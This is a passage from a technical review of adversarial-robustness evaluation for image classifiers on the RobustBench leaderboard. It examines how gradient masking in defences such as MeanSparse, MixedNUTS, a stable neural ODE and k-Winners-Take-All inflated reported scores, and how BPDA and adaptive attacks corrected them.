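Both mixtures have about twice as many weights as their robust networks. MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation per image, and adaptive smoothing 51% more. To check whether size alone explained the benefit, Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as their WideResNet-34-10 mixture, and it did no better than the smaller original. But they kept the smaller network's training settings, and Wu, Chen and colleagues had shown that wider networks need a stronger penalty, so a single large network might do better than this result suggests.

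MixedNUTS is also harder to test. An output of exactly 0 or 1 provides no gradient, and the flat part of GELU blocks some of the robust network's gradient. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore attacked the real system using gradients from a differentiable copy, which keeps the ordinary network's probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation.

On CIFAR-100, measured robust accuracy was 42.97% without the bypass and 41.80% with it, so the first figure was at least 1.17 points too high. Without the bypass, the gradient-free Square Attack found only 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks had missed. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is 0.12 points, which is below the 0.2-point threshold for RobustBench's warning.

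### How an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

A flat component, such as the rounding step described earlier, gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. An output that jumps with tiny changes to the input also misleads the attack, because the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. Researchers call both problems gradient masking.

Square Attack, which uses random search, can catch some of these cases, but it is usually weaker than a working gradient attack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that one adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 57.37% accuracy under Square Attack alone and 49.12% under gradient attacks. If a component had blocked the gradient attacks completely, Square Attack would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by about eight points.

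An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. One kind, called BPDA, runs the network unchanged but computes gradients with a smooth function in place of the component that lacks usable ones. Another creates altered images using a similar network that has usable gradients, then tests them on the defended network.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by adding an operation before each activation function. One pass through the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. The operation then replaces any value a that lies close to its channel's mean:

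$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le w\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The width w is the same for the whole network. If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and w is 0.25, every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5, and a value of 0.56 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit them.

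Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to the record model by Bartoldson and colleagues, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, MeanSparse is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, but they offer two pieces of evidence that the gain is real. On a ResNet-18, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changing the values MeanSparse would suppress, and under this attack the modified ResNet-18 had 53.56% accuracy, compared with 51.56% for the original.

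That adaptive attack avoids the flat regions but does not restore the missing gradients. BPDA restores them, and on RobustBench it cut the record score from 75.28% to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the unmodified network. This deficit is only 61 images, and the modified network was tested with additional attacks, so it is weak evidence that MeanSparse reduces robustness. But the claimed gain of 1.57 points disappeared under BPDA.

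The score of a second MeanSparse entry, built on the redesigned WideResNet-70-16, fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, which is 2.13 points below its base model's score. Amini and colleagues also report AutoAttack gains of 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet. These corrections make those gains doubtful until someone repeats the tests with BPDA. Bunzel still uses an uncorrected score, 75.28%, in naming MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

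### How far the corrections move models

The stable neural ODE adds a block to a WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues. The block computes its output by solving a differential equation designed to bring slightly different inputs towards the same state. The combined model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, but it fell to 64.20% when the model was also tested on images computed to fool the original WideResNet. The original has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, so the block raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.4.

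k-Winners-Take-All is an activation function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values survive, so the output jumps. As described earlier, restarting Square Attack many times cut its accuracy well below the AutoAttack score. RobustBench also notes that a separate adaptive attack left only 0.16% on another network with the same activation function.

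The table uses the same trend line as before.

| Entry | C | R, AutoAttack | R, best known | Distance before | Distance after | Base model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +8.6 | +6.4 | +6.9 |
| MeanSparse, redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +5.9 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | +4.4 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
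| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 | −29.0 | −40.1 | not listed |

A stronger attack does not change clean accuracy, so on ordinary axes each correction moves the model down relative to any line by exactly the drop in robust accuracy. The line mainly provides a scale for judging the size of the corrections. They range from 2.2 to 11.1 points, while the 16 fitted models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

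The change in each entry's robust accuracy under stronger attacks is more informative than its distance from the line. The first three entries are much larger networks than those used to fit the line. k-Winners-Take-All has a clean accuracy far below the range of the fitted networks, but its originally published robust accuracy of 52.4% would still have put it 4.9 points above the line.

Only five of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard have a best known robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. These are the four in the table and MixedNUTS, which fell from 70.08% to 69.71%. All five contain an unusual component, and four are among the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy. An overestimate moves a model up the ranking, so the scores furthest above the line are the most likely to be overestimates. RobustBench's automatic warning flags the neural ODE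 and k-Winners-Take-All but neither MeanSparse entry.

Before taking an outlier as evidence for a design, one should check whether anyone has attacked it in a way that bypasses its unusual component, and compare the lowest accuracy found with that of the same network without the component. Without this check, a lead of two or three points may not be real, since the corrections to MeanSparse were at least that large. Redesigned networks built from ordinary convolutions and smooth activation functions need less caution because attacks can use their gradients. Where the leaderboard lists a stronger attack on any of the other 93 models, that attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points.
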